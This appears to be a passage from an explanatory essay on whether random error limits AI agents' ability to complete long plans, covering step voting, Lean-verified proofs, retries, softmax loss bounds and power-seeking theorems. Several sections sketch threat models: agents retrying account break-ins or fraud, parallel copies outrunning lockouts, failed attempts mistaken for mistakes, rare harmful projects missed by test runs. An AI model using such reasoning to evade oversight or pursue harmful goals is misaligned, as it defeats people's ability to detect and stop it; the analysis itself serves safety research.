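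Errors that recurred on the same move were the main threat to the method. In a trial of 10,000 moves, no move had an error in both of two separate runs. In the full task, however, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on even a single move, more votes would have made that wrong answer more likely to win.

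Randomness helped here. The first vote on each move used a temperature of zero, and later votes used 0.1 so that they could differ. Identical deterministic calculations would have repeated the first answer, including any mistakes, and combining samples removes only the part of the error that varies between them.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and the position of the disks contained all the information the model needed. They tested only the execution of a given strategy, which they distinguish from insight, the ability to find one.

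Voting also works badly on large pieces of work. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and has to submit 50 steps at once, only about one submission in 200 is entirely correct. Someone has to split the task into small steps first, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be split this way.

They argue that such systems could be safer than one powerful model, since each copy sees only its own small step and people can inspect that step. This is plausible when the people in charge want to inspect the steps. But the result also means that a per-step error rate does not limit the length of the plans a system can carry out, even if the system contains only weak, noisy models. If someone else splits up a harmful plan, each copy may see too little of it to recognize its purpose.

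### A proof with every step checked

The best evidence for stepwise checking on a hard task is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model wrote the new version in 11 days, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

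The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If Lean had not checked them, the agents would have needed an error rate below about one in 42,000 to have an even chance of getting them all right. Because Lean rejects any proof with a gap, and a failed proof damages nothing, an agent could be wrong far more often than that and try again.

Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the right one to prove. If a statement is false, no number of tries will prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning about a family of functions, and the second agent dropped its planned approach.

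The first few attempts at the whole project failed even though Lean was checking the proofs. The agents lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others. About 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. A new run that can reuse parts of an old one has a better chance of succeeding than the old one had.

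*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second project that went much faster. A team of 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first. Each agent worked on its own copy of the files, claimed tasks through a shared database and submitted its proofs to an automatic grader. The team had a head start because Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project.

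The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's argument depends. According to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, one agent had put the chance of finishing this part below 1%. The lead agent later assigned about 750 others to it. They broke the theorem into 2,418 smaller tasks across up to ten levels and completed it 18 minutes before the run ended. Because the agents kept splitting the problem until Lean accepted the pieces, they could succeed even if none of them was likely to prove the whole theorem at once.

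TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* stresses that this was verification, not discovery. The agents knew that the theorem was true and roughly how the argument went, but they had to find most of the intermediate steps themselves, which took far more planning than the Towers of Hanoi. Few other tasks have a checker like Lean, which gives a definite answer as often as anyone asks. A company negotiating a merger, for example, has no comparable way to check its decisions.

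### Repeating whole runs

An agent that can neither steer nor check its steps may still be able to start again. If each run succeeds with probability s, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in m runs is

1 − (1 − s)^m

A 100-step plan with a 3% risk of a fatal error at each step succeeds in only about 5% of runs, but it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 runs.

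The formula assumes that an agent has the same chance of success on every attempt. A success rate of 5% can also mean that the agent always succeeds at one task in 20 and never at the other 19, in which case 60 runs at each task complete no more tasks than one run. Real agents fall between these two cases, as GPT-5's repeated runs in METR's tests showed, so retries help mainly with tasks that an agent sometimes completes.

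The agent, or whoever is running it, also needs to recognize a success. If an agent tries sixty passwords, the right one is obvious because it opens the account. The best of sixty business plans is harder to identify, and an agent that can't identify it gains little by writing more than one.

Finally, a failed run must leave the agent free to try again. Suppose each failure carries some chance that there will be no further runs, perhaps because people notice the attempt and shut the agent down, or because the opportunity disappears. For an agent that succeeds on 5% of its runs and makes at most 60 of them, the results are as follows:

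| Chance that a failed run is the last | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

If a failed run is as likely to end the attempts as a run is to succeed, the agent's overall chance of success is about one-half. The risk that a failure ends the attempts is the main limit on retries, and people can often impose it deliberately. A bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with unlimited guesses would always find it. A machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses reduces the thief's chance to 0.03%.

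Two things weaken this protection. Copies of an agent can make their attempts at the same time, so all 60 runs may be under way before anyone reacts to the first failure. An agent can also correct some errors before it acts, by drawing many samples of what to do next and comparing them. The action is still irreversible, but it is much less likely to result from a random error. Comparing samples does not help if the agent has misjudged the situation, since all the samples may then contain the same mistake.

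Repeating runs can increase harm even when it does not increase the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 5% success rate fails an average of 19 times before its first success. If each failed run corrupts a database or defrauds someone, the failures may do more harm to the victims than the success.

### Which harmful goals allow correction

Some harmful goals let an agent detect its failures and try again, so random errors mostly slow it down. An agent trying to break into computer accounts learns at once whether an attempt has worked, usually loses little by failing, and can move on to another target. A fraudster who sends the same false invoice to thousands of companies needs only a few to pay. Defenders against such agents have to rely on lockouts and on cutting off access after the first suspicious attempt.

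An agent trying to make money can also correct many of its errors, whether its purpose is harmful or not. It can check its balance to see whether a strategy is working, and a small loss leaves it enough to continue. Backlund and Petersson chose a business for their test partly because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital. A trader with a slight advantage and a large reserve will probably avoid ruin, like the walker far from the cliff, but with almost no reserve it will probably be ruined despite its advantage.

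Errors in a secret plan against watchful people are much harder to correct. The agent can't learn by trial and error which actions will give it away, and it can't start again after people have noticed. Persuading a particular official to hand over control is similar, because a clumsy first attempt puts the official on guard. Feedback can also arrive too late to be useful. An agent trying to shift a country's politics over ten years would get little reliable evidence along the way about which actions were working.

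Many plans combine steps that can be retried with steps that can't. A burglar can practice for months on an identical lock at home, where mistakes do no harm, and then needs only a few minutes of irreversible action. Suppose an agent's plan has 10,000 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each. If every error were fatal, the agent would almost never finish. If it can test and repeat all but ten of the steps in private, it completes the plan about 90% of the time. How well random error protects against a plan therefore depends less on the plan's length than on the number of steps the agent can't rehearse, check or repeat.

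People can add to that count by watching the preparation as well as the final act, and by attaching consequences to failed attempts. This works only if they recognize the attempt. When an AI agent sends a file to the wrong place, it may have made an ordinary mistake or failed at something worse, and the two can look identical in the records. Operators who assume it was a mistake and restart the agent give it another try.

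## What randomness costs a capable agent, and when it helps

An agent loses little by choosing at random if it rarely picks anything much worse than its best option. An agent that knows roughly what its options are worth can randomize in this way and so limit its average loss.

### The most that softmax sampling can cost

Under the softmax formula, the gap in value between two actions determines the ratio of their probabilities. If an action is worth d less than the best one, then

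d = temperature × ln(probability of the best action / probability of this action)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The agent's average loss per decision is the average of d over all the actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. That average works out as

average loss = temperature × (H + ln(probability of the best action))

Here H is the entropy of the choice, the average of ln(1 / probability), which is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its choices. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the loss is at most temperature × H. Entropy is greatest when all the actions are equally likely, and it then equals ln(number of actions). Therefore

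average loss ≤ temperature × ln(number of actions)

With four actions and a temperature of 1, the limit is 1.39, however bad the worst action is. An agent that slips uniformly has no such limit. The table compares the two on actions worth 10, 9, 0 and −100:

| Value of the action | Softmax, temperature 1 | Uniform slip, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.1% | 96.25% |
| 9 | 26.9% | 1.25% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 1.25% |
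| −100 | about 1 in 10^48 | 1.25% |
| Average loss | 0.27 | 1.51 |

The softmax agent takes the best action less often than the slipping agent but loses less than a fifth as much. Most of the slipping agent's loss comes from the disaster. If the disaster were worth −1,000, the slipping agent's average loss would rise to 12.8, while the softmax agent's would stay at 0.27.

The limit on the average loss rises slowly with the number of actions, but an agent with enough bad options can still choose badly most of the time. Suppose an agent has one good action and 100,000 others, each worth 9.4 less. At temperature 1, it takes each bad action less than once in 100,000 decisions, but it takes some bad action 89% of the time. It loses 8.4 on average, and the limit is 11.5. A language model is in a similar position whenever only one token in its vocabulary is right.

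The limit extends to a long series of decisions. Suppose the agent discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. Let the value of an action include everything that would follow if the agent chose perfectly from then on. The first random choice then costs at most temperature × ln(number of actions), the second at most γ times that, the third at most γ² times that, and so on. Adding these up gives

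total loss ≤ temperature × ln(number of actions) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99, the total loss is at most 100 times the limit for one decision. An agent that can earn up to 1 point per step could earn a total of at most 100 points. With four actions and a temperature of 0.1, it loses at most 13.9 of those points. At a temperature of 1, the limit is 139 points, more than the agent could earn, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. For a long project, the temperature has to be low enough that small losses at thousands of steps don't add up to a large one.

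The derivation assumes that the agent knows the true values. If each of its estimates could be wrong by up to x, the limit on a single decision rises by 2x. The values also reflect only the agent's own goal, so an agent with a harmful goal, good estimates and a low temperature will achieve nearly as much of that goal as a deterministic agent would.

### Why people can be inconsistent and still finish long projects

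People also choose inconsistently, often picking a different gamble when they see the same pair again after other questions. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, tested whether people do this deliberately because they like to mix their choices.

In their first experiment, the researchers used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate how each participant valued different prizes and risks, and 37 other pairs to look for reversals. The closer two lotteries were in value to a participant, the more often that participant switched between them. Some participants also chose to randomize when the researchers offered it openly, but the mixtures they asked for did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In the third experiment, when a coin toss cost money, participants chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never did. The researchers conclude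 that most inconsistency comes from noise in how people judge value.

A softmax chooser behaves in a similar way. For two options at temperature 1, the formula gives:

| Gap in value | Chance of choosing differently the second time | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 0.0005 |

Reversals are most common when the gap in value between the options is small, and the average loss never exceeds 0.28, however large the gap. A person can keep changing their mind about lottery tickets and still spend six years qualifying as a doctor, because on most days the gap between continuing and dropping out is large.

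This comparison is limited because the experiments involved small decisions about money, and people on long projects have contracts, calendars and colleagues to keep them to a plan. But if an agent often reverses its choices in a test, evaluators need to know how much was at stake in those choices before concluding that it can't pursue a distant goal.

### How temperature affects language-model agents

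A language model's scores are not the values of its actions, so the limit on how much value an agent loses by softmax selection doesn't apply to it directly. Only experiments can show how much a higher temperature reduces the model's performance.

Raising a model's temperature from 0 to 1 reduces its performance by anywhere from almost nothing to a moderate amount. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four open models answered 1,094 questions at both temperatures, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), most models did worse on mechanical engineering problems as the temperature rose if they answered without reasoning first, with the largest drop from 54% to 42%. One model that reasoned first improved.

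Agents can benefit from some randomness if they check their ideas before acting. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) describes an agent for physical tasks that generates several possible actions and uses a second model to compare them. The agent succeeded 52.6% of the time at temperature 0, 60.0% at 1.25 and 47.0% at 2. According to the researchers, the candidates were too alike at low temperatures for the comparison to help, and at high temperatures they were all bad.

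The best temperature also differs between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two models as agents at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best at around 0.85 to 1.0. The other did best at 0.55, but temperature affected it less, possibly because its decoder was already set to exclude unlikely tokens.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, show how much this exclusion matters. They had agents fix real software bugs under several rules for which tokens the decoder may choose. The table gives the share of 50 bugs that a small Qwen model fixed when it could take up to 500 steps:

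| Tokens the decoder may choose | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 46% | 0% |
| The most likely ones that together cover 90% of the probability (top-p) | 46% | 0% |
| Those at least a tenth as likely as the top one (min-p) | 46% | 48% |
| Those scoring within one standard deviation of the top one (top-nσ) | 52% | 52% |

At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule made little difference. At 1.5, the agent either worked as well as before or fixed nothing, depending on the rule. The gap persisted at temperature 2 on 100 new bugs, where three Qwen models fixed 46%, 62% and 53% under top-nσ and none under top-p.

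A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so top-p needs far more tokens to reach 90% of the total. At one point in a story written by a Llama model, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens top-p allowed from 4 to 51,845. Each of the new tokens was very unlikely, but there were so many that the model often drew one, as in the example of the 100,000 bad actions. The coding agents' commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. Under top-nσ, the set of allowed tokens does not change with temperature, because raising the temperature shrinks both the gaps between scores and the scores' standard deviation by the same factor.

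The top-nσ agents were less random than a temperature of 2 suggests. In the researchers' writing tests, this rule left only one token to choose from at the typical step, so the model had a real choice at only some steps. The agents' success therefore shows only that an agent can tolerate random choices among a few good candidates at some steps. Anyone who runs an open model can also choose the sampling rule, which determines whether a high temperature disables the agent or barely affects it.

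### Planning around one's own noise

If an agent knows that it will sometimes slip, it can choose a plan in which slips do little harm. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, gives an example in the section *Q-learning*. An agent has to get from one corner of a grid to another, and a cliff runs along the edge between them. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. On 10% of its moves, it slips and goes in a direction chosen uniformly at random.

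The book compares two ways of learning what each action is worth. Q-learning assumes that the agent will always choose the best action from then on. It finds the shortest path, which runs along the cliff, and the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa learns from what the agent actually does next, including its random actions. It finds a longer path farther from the edge and scores better.

On the usual grid of four rows and twelve columns, the shortest path has 11 squares next to the cliff. On each, the agent has a 2.5% chance of slipping over the edge, so it falls on about one attempt in four. Walking along the far side of the grid instead adds only four steps. The right plan depends on the amount of noise, and an agent that slipped once in 1,000 steps would do better to walk along the cliff.

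An agent's slip rate therefore doesn't predict how often it will fail on its own. The earlier calculations of compounding error assumed a fixed plan, but a capable agent can look for a plan with fewer steps at which a slip is fatal, just as a waiter with shaky hands can carry one glass at a time. Changing plans protects the agent only if it knows how noisy its actions are and a safer plan exists. Some goals can be reached only by plans in which a slip could be fatal.

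The Q-learning agent overestimates how well it will choose later. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) studies agents that underestimate this. A model trained to predict what people do can be made to act by having it predict what someone would probably do next, given that they go on to succeed. The prediction assumes that the person's later choices will be as good or bad as those in the training data. But the agent will make those choices itself, by the same method, and may choose much better.

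Their example is a race in the mountains, where the agent first chooses between a ridge and a forest. On the ridge, one turn at the next fork leads to a fast finish, which always counts as success, and the other leads into a chasm. In the forest, both turns lead to a slow finish, which counts as success three-quarters of the time. If people take every turn at random, those on the ridge succeed half the time and those in the forest three-quarters of the time. The agent chooses between the routes in proportion to these success rates, so it takes the ridge with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40%. But once on the ridge, it would always take the turn to the finish, because nobody who took the other turn succeeded, so it should choose the ridge every time.

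Karwowski and Douglas call this failure to anticipate one's own later choices incoherence. Retraining the agent on its own actions reduces incoherence, because the model then predicts that the agent will turn the right way on the ridge. In the race, the chance of taking the ridge rises from 40% to 47% after one round of retraining, 54% after two and 90% after nine. They prove that retraining never makes the agent's results worse on average. If the agent starts with some chance of taking every action, retraining eventually leads to the best possible policy.

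They also prove that when each action's outcome is certain, retraining is equivalent to lowering a temperature. The tenth policy in the series is the one the agent would have had at a tenth of the original temperature. This temperature sets how strongly the prospect of success affects each choice, so it differs from the decoder's temperature for sampling tokens. The equivalence fails when outcomes are random.

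Developers already train language-model agents on the results of the agents' own actions, so this weakness should shrink as training continues. The evidence so far comes from mathematics and from tests on 140 small artificial problems with at most 122 states each. In those tests, agents' results improved almost in step as their incoherence fell. Karwowski and Douglas suggest testing larger models on a game such as chess, where researchers can calculate exactly how far an agent misjudges its own future moves.

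### When a random policy is the best one

An agent that can see everything relevant to its decision, and has no opponent, never needs to randomize. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) states the standard result that every such problem with a finite number of states has an optimal deterministic policy. The value of a random choice is an average of the values of the actions it might select, so it can't be higher than the value of the best one. Randomizing between equally good actions leaves the value unchanged.

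Randomness can help when an agent can't tell its situations apart. For example, an agent with no memory might start at one end of a three-cell corridor with the goal in the middle. The two end cells look identical, so a deterministic policy must choose the same action in both. If that action is "go right", the agent succeeds from the left cell but walks into the wall forever from the right cell. An agent that chooses its direction by coin toss at each step always reaches the goal eventually, after two steps on average.

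Singh and colleagues prove that the advantage of the random policy can be arbitrarily large. In their example, two situations look identical to the agent but require different actions. The right action earns a reward and moves the agent to the other situation, while the wrong one incurs an equal penalty. The best deterministic policy without memory earns one reward and is then penalized at every step, but choosing actions by coin toss breaks even on average.

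*Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, has a similar example with less extreme results. An agent has to reach the end of a short corridor of three identical-looking cells, and the controls for left and right are reversed in the middle one. If the agent chooses right about 59% of the time, it needs an average of 11.6 steps. It needs more than 44 if it chooses right 95% of the time, and more than 82 if it chooses left 95% of the time.

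Memory is better than randomness in all these cases. An agent that can remember its last move crosses the short corridor in three steps by going right, left and right. In the corridor with the goal in the middle, it can try one direction and then the other, which takes 1.5 steps on average. A language-model agent usually has a record of what it has done, so it seldom needs randomness for this purpose. Copies of an agent may still need it. If two identical copies have to divide two tasks without communicating and follow the same deterministic rule, they will pick the same task. If each tosses a coin, they split the work half the time.

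Opponents are another reason to randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who shows heads 70% of the time loses 70% of the rounds to an opponent who has noticed. Only a player who chooses at random, with equal chances of heads and tails, is safe from such an opponent. Choosing among options with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

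Bluffing in poker works the same way. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and a player who holds either a certain winner or a worthless hand bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if exactly one-third of these bets are bluffs. If the player bluffs more often than that, the opponent should always call, and if less often, the opponent should always fold. Being unpredictable is what protects the player, so a secret rule for when to bluff would work as well as chance until the opponent figured it out.

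Randomness can also help an agent learn. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%. An agent tries each once and then always plays the one with the better average so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better machine fails on its only try and the worse one pays. The better machine's average then stays at zero while the worse one's stays above zero, so the agent never goes back to the better machine. Occasional random choices are a convenient way to prevent this, but a fixed rule, such as returning now and then to the machine the agent has tried least, would also work.

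### Whether language models can randomize on purpose

A language model may be unable to carry out a chosen mixed strategy even though its outputs vary. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested this with a game in which a security agent guards four servers and can inspect one at a time. An attacker who has watched the agent's habits then picks a server to attack. The agent's best defense is to choose which server to inspect at random, with equal probability, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate.

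The researchers told three of Google's Gemini models to give each of four servers an equal chance, and asked each model to choose one in 1,024 separate calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time, B about 30% of the time, and the other two almost never. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time. Against the least predictable of the three, the attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time.

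The models could explain the right strategy but not carry it out. When asked for random numbers, they favored a few, such as 7 and 42. A Qwen model with its reasoning turned off answered 42 every time it was asked for a number between 1 and 100. Sometimes the order of the options mattered more than their content. One model choosing between directions preferred "up" when the options were listed in one order, but "left" and "right" when they were listed in another.

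Changing the temperature did not fix this. At every setting tested, from 0 to 10, the outputs failed a statistical test for the requested distribution. Higher temperatures brought the proportions somewhat closer to the target, but at extreme settings the models often failed to answer in the required format. The bias is in the scores themselves. The Qwen and OLMo models had scores much closer to even before they were trained as assistants, so that training probably made the problem worse.

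The models did much better with an outside source of randomness. When the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen models as small as 8 billion parameters correctly converted it into a draw from the requested distribution. A programming tool was less reliable because it could start from the same seed each time. Gemini 3.0 Pro avoided this when the researchers told it to set the seed from the clock. Gu and colleagues suggest giving agents a tool that keeps its random state between calls.

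Without a random-number generator, a language-model agent can be predictable in contests that call for randomness, and it can still make random errors in tasks that require exactness. Its predictability could help people defending against a hostile agent, since they might learn its habits. But this advantage is unreliable, because a random-number generator is one of the easiest tools to give an agent.

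### Whether noisy agents still tend to seek power

Many researchers worry that capable agents will tend to seek power, because staying in operation and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal. Turner and others proved a version of this for agents that choose optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later showed that the tendency does not depend on optimal choice, so adding noise to an agent's choices would not necessarily remove it. They use "seeking power" to mean keeping many possible outcomes within reach.

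Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, and each is a different goal. An agent that always picks the most valuable ending goes right under four of the six goals. A softmax agent at temperature 1 goes right under those four with a probability of at least 99.3%. Under the other two, where death is worth the most, it goes left with a probability of about 99.3%.

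Averaged over all six goals, the softmax agent survives two-thirds of the time at any temperature, because each ending has each value equally often across those goals. Raising the temperature only makes the agent's choices more random under any one goal.

The general result depends on a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as death, and B a larger one, such as survival. An agent's way of choosing is retargetable from A to B if, for every goal that makes it favor A, rearranging the values that the goal assigns to outcomes can make it favor B. Suppose each such goal has n rearrangements of this kind (two in Pac-Man), and no two goals share one. Then at least n times as many goals lead the agent to favor B as A.

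Many noisy ways of choosing have this property, including softmax sampling, picking at random among good-enough outcomes, taking the best of a few random options, and quantilizing (drawing at random from the best-scoring fraction of the options). An agent that always picks the worst outcome also has it, as does one that ignores its goal and picks an ending at random. These last two show that the theorem is about the number of outcomes on each side, not how competently an agent pursues power.

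The type of noise also matters. In these examples, the agent may choose its outcome at random, but it then reaches that outcome reliably. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. If an agent makes so many errors along the way that it can never reach the distant outcomes, changing its goal won't make it pursue them.

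Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must get past deadly traps to leave the first room. Leaving makes far more outcomes possible, so most goals favor it. But DQN, an older learning algorithm, could not leave the room under any of the reward settings they considered, so it was not retargetable in this sense. Better algorithms can explore more of the game, and they expect retargetability to increase with capability. Noise therefore weakens the tendency if it makes an agent incompetent, but not if it only makes the agent's choice of outcome less certain.

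The theorem compares goals with their rearrangements and counts them all equally. Training does not pick goals this way, and Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over the world. They also note that the results are not concerning if the agent's goals match human interests, and are less concerning if retargeting changes only the agent's immediate actions, not the final outcome. How likely a real agent is to seek power depends on which goals its training tends to produce, which can't be determined by counting the possible goals.

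## What the coherence theorems say about randomizing

An agent that takes one route today and another tomorrow may seem to have no stable preference between them, and so no goal that could explain both choices. Discussions of what stable preferences require usually start from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

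The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option that gives each of its possible outcomes with a known probability, so a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. There are four axioms, or starting assumptions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
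- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that has X among its prizes to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a way to give each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

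Suppose a woman likes a beach holiday best, a city trip second and staying at home least. By continuity, some gamble between the beach and home is exactly as good to her as a guaranteed city trip. If that gamble gives a 40% chance of the beach, and we value the beach at 10 and home at 0, the city trip is worth 4.

Now she tosses a coin between the beach and the city. By independence, swapping the city trip for the equally good lottery makes no difference to her. The coin toss is then as good as a 70% chance of the beach (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), so it is worth 7, halfway between 10 and 4.

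The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. A loss of 3 is meaningful only relative to other differences, such as the gap of 10 between the beach and home.

### What a mixture is worth

The same reasoning works for any two options and any probability p:

expected utility of the mixture = p × (expected utility of X) + (1 − p) × (expected utility of Y)

Randomizing between two options never gives an agent more on average than always taking the best one. If both options are worth 10, every mixture of them is worth 10, so the agent loses nothing by randomizing. If one is worth 10 and the other 4, an agent that takes the worse one a tenth of the time gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average, which is 0.6 less than if it always took the better one.

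Zollman (2020) explains in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that an expected-utility maximizer will mix only options it considers equally good, and never has to mix at all. It also has no reason to prefer a fair coin to a biased one. Tossing a coin therefore adds infinitely many options that are just as good, and the tie remains. The agent has no regrets when the coin lands, because it did not mind which way the coin fell.

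The critics' reply therefore has a narrower basis than it first seems to. A softmax agent choosing between actions worth 10 and 9 at temperature 1 takes the worse one 27% of the time. The actions are not tied, so the theorem doesn't justify that choice. It is a mistake by the agent's own standards, though the average loss is small.

An agent can also satisfy the axioms without being competent. For example, one that is indifferent between all outcomes could act completely at random forever without violating any axiom.

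### Drawing once or drawing at every step

The axioms cover a single choice between lotteries, while a long project involves many choices in a row. An agent can randomize over these choices by drawing a complete plan at the start and following it, or by drawing a new action at each step. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if agents have perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have observed and done, every agent of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that behaves the same way.

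For example, one courier picks the day's route at random before leaving home, choosing "bridge, then market" with probability 50%, "bridge, then park" with 25% and "tunnel, then park" with 25%. A second courier picks a direction at random at each junction. To match the first courier's probabilities, the second takes the bridge 75% of the time. After the bridge, the second courier turns toward the market with probability 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds, and after the tunnel always goes by the park. The chance of "bridge, then market" is then 0.75 × 2/3 = 50%, and the other two routes match as well.

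The conversion also works in reverse. The second courier could make every draw at home, write down what to do at each junction, and follow the list.

A language-model agent that samples every token resembles the courier who draws at each junction. If the seed, model and arithmetic are fixed, all its draws are settled in advance, like the courier's list. A sampling agent is therefore equivalent to a deterministic agent picked at random from a very large collection. Some of these agents may pursue a goal competently and others may make a mistake at the third step, but Kuhn's theorem doesn't determine how many of each there are.

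The theorem fails without perfect recall. Zollman describes a professor who drives home past two identical barns and, on reaching one, can't remember whether it is the first or the second. Turning at the second barn leads home, which is worth 3. Turning at the first is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. A deterministic plan has to treat the barns alike, so it is worth either 0 or 1, and choosing randomly between such plans can't average more than 1. But if the professor randomizes separately at each barn, turning with probability 1/4, the average is 9/8. Language-model agents are rarely in the professor's position unless their record of past steps grows so long that its early parts drop out.

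### Why a random start need not prevent a steady finish

Kuhn's theorem doesn't make every step-by-step randomizer equivalent to every agent that draws once. On the ten-stage trails described earlier, the hiker who tosses a coin once at the start always completes a whole trail, while the hiker who tosses again at every stage, regardless of the trail so far, does so on average once in 512 trips. To match the first hiker, a step-by-step randomizer would have to toss at the first stage and then always stay on the same trail.

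Many agents would fall somewhere between these hikers. The table shows what happens if a hiker tosses a fair coin at the first stage and then usually, but not always, stays on the current trail:

| Chance of staying on the current trail at each later stage | Trips that follow one trail all the way |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% |

At any given stage, each of these hikers is on each trail half the time, so an evaluator who looked only at stage six would see the same 50/50 split in all five cases. The evaluator would need to look at complete trips to tell which hikers can follow a plan.

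An agent can therefore behave differently from one run to the next and still pursue a goal steadily within each run, even if it picked that goal for no reason. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* describes a hypothetical superintelligent system that breaks into the Pentagon's computers only because it happened to aim itself in that direction and then followed through.

Suppose an agent picks one of 100 projects at random at the start of each run and carries it out reliably, and one of the projects is harmful. Across runs, the agent looks as though it has no goal. Twenty test runs would have an 82% chance of missing the harmful project, but the agent would carry it out about 100 times in 10,000 deployed runs.

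An expected-utility maximizer would have a reason to stick with the first project it draws. It may be indifferent between the 100 projects at the start, but a half-finished project needs less work than a new one, so it then prefers to continue. A language model is not guaranteed to behave this way. Its earlier text can keep it on one plan, but experiments are needed to find out how strong this effect is.

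### Agents that prefer to randomize

Some agents may want to randomize even when their options are not tied, which no expected-utility maximizer would do. Zollman gives the example of a traveler choosing between an early flight that protects his career and a later one that gives him the morning with his family. The early flight scores 1 for career and 0 for family, and the later one scores the reverse. The traveler doesn't know how to weigh the two values, so he judges each option by its worse score, which is 0 for both flights. A coin toss between them averages 0.5 on both values, so he prefers the toss to either flight. This preference violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, under which a mixture of two options worth 0 must also be worth 0.

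*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models people who vary their choices on purpose. In the general model, a person picks the mixture of available options that gives the best distribution of final outcomes. In a more specific version, the person has several utility functions. For each function, the person finds the certain sum of money that would be as good as a given gamble, then values the gamble at the lowest of these sums.

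This cautious person also gives extra weight to certainty, a well-known departure from expected utility. The researchers prove that, with finitely many utility functions, such a person strictly wants to randomize if and only if they have this bias.

Their model makes the testable prediction that removing an option can make a remaining one less likely to be chosen. Most models of noisy choice rule this out. In softmax sampling, for example, the lost option's probability is shared among the rest. Deliberate randomizers differ because they choose options that complement each other. Suppose the traveler could also take a train that scores 0.3 for both career and family. While both flights are available, he tosses a coin between them and ignores the train. If the early flight sells out, he takes the train every time, and the chance of his taking the later flight falls from 50% to zero.

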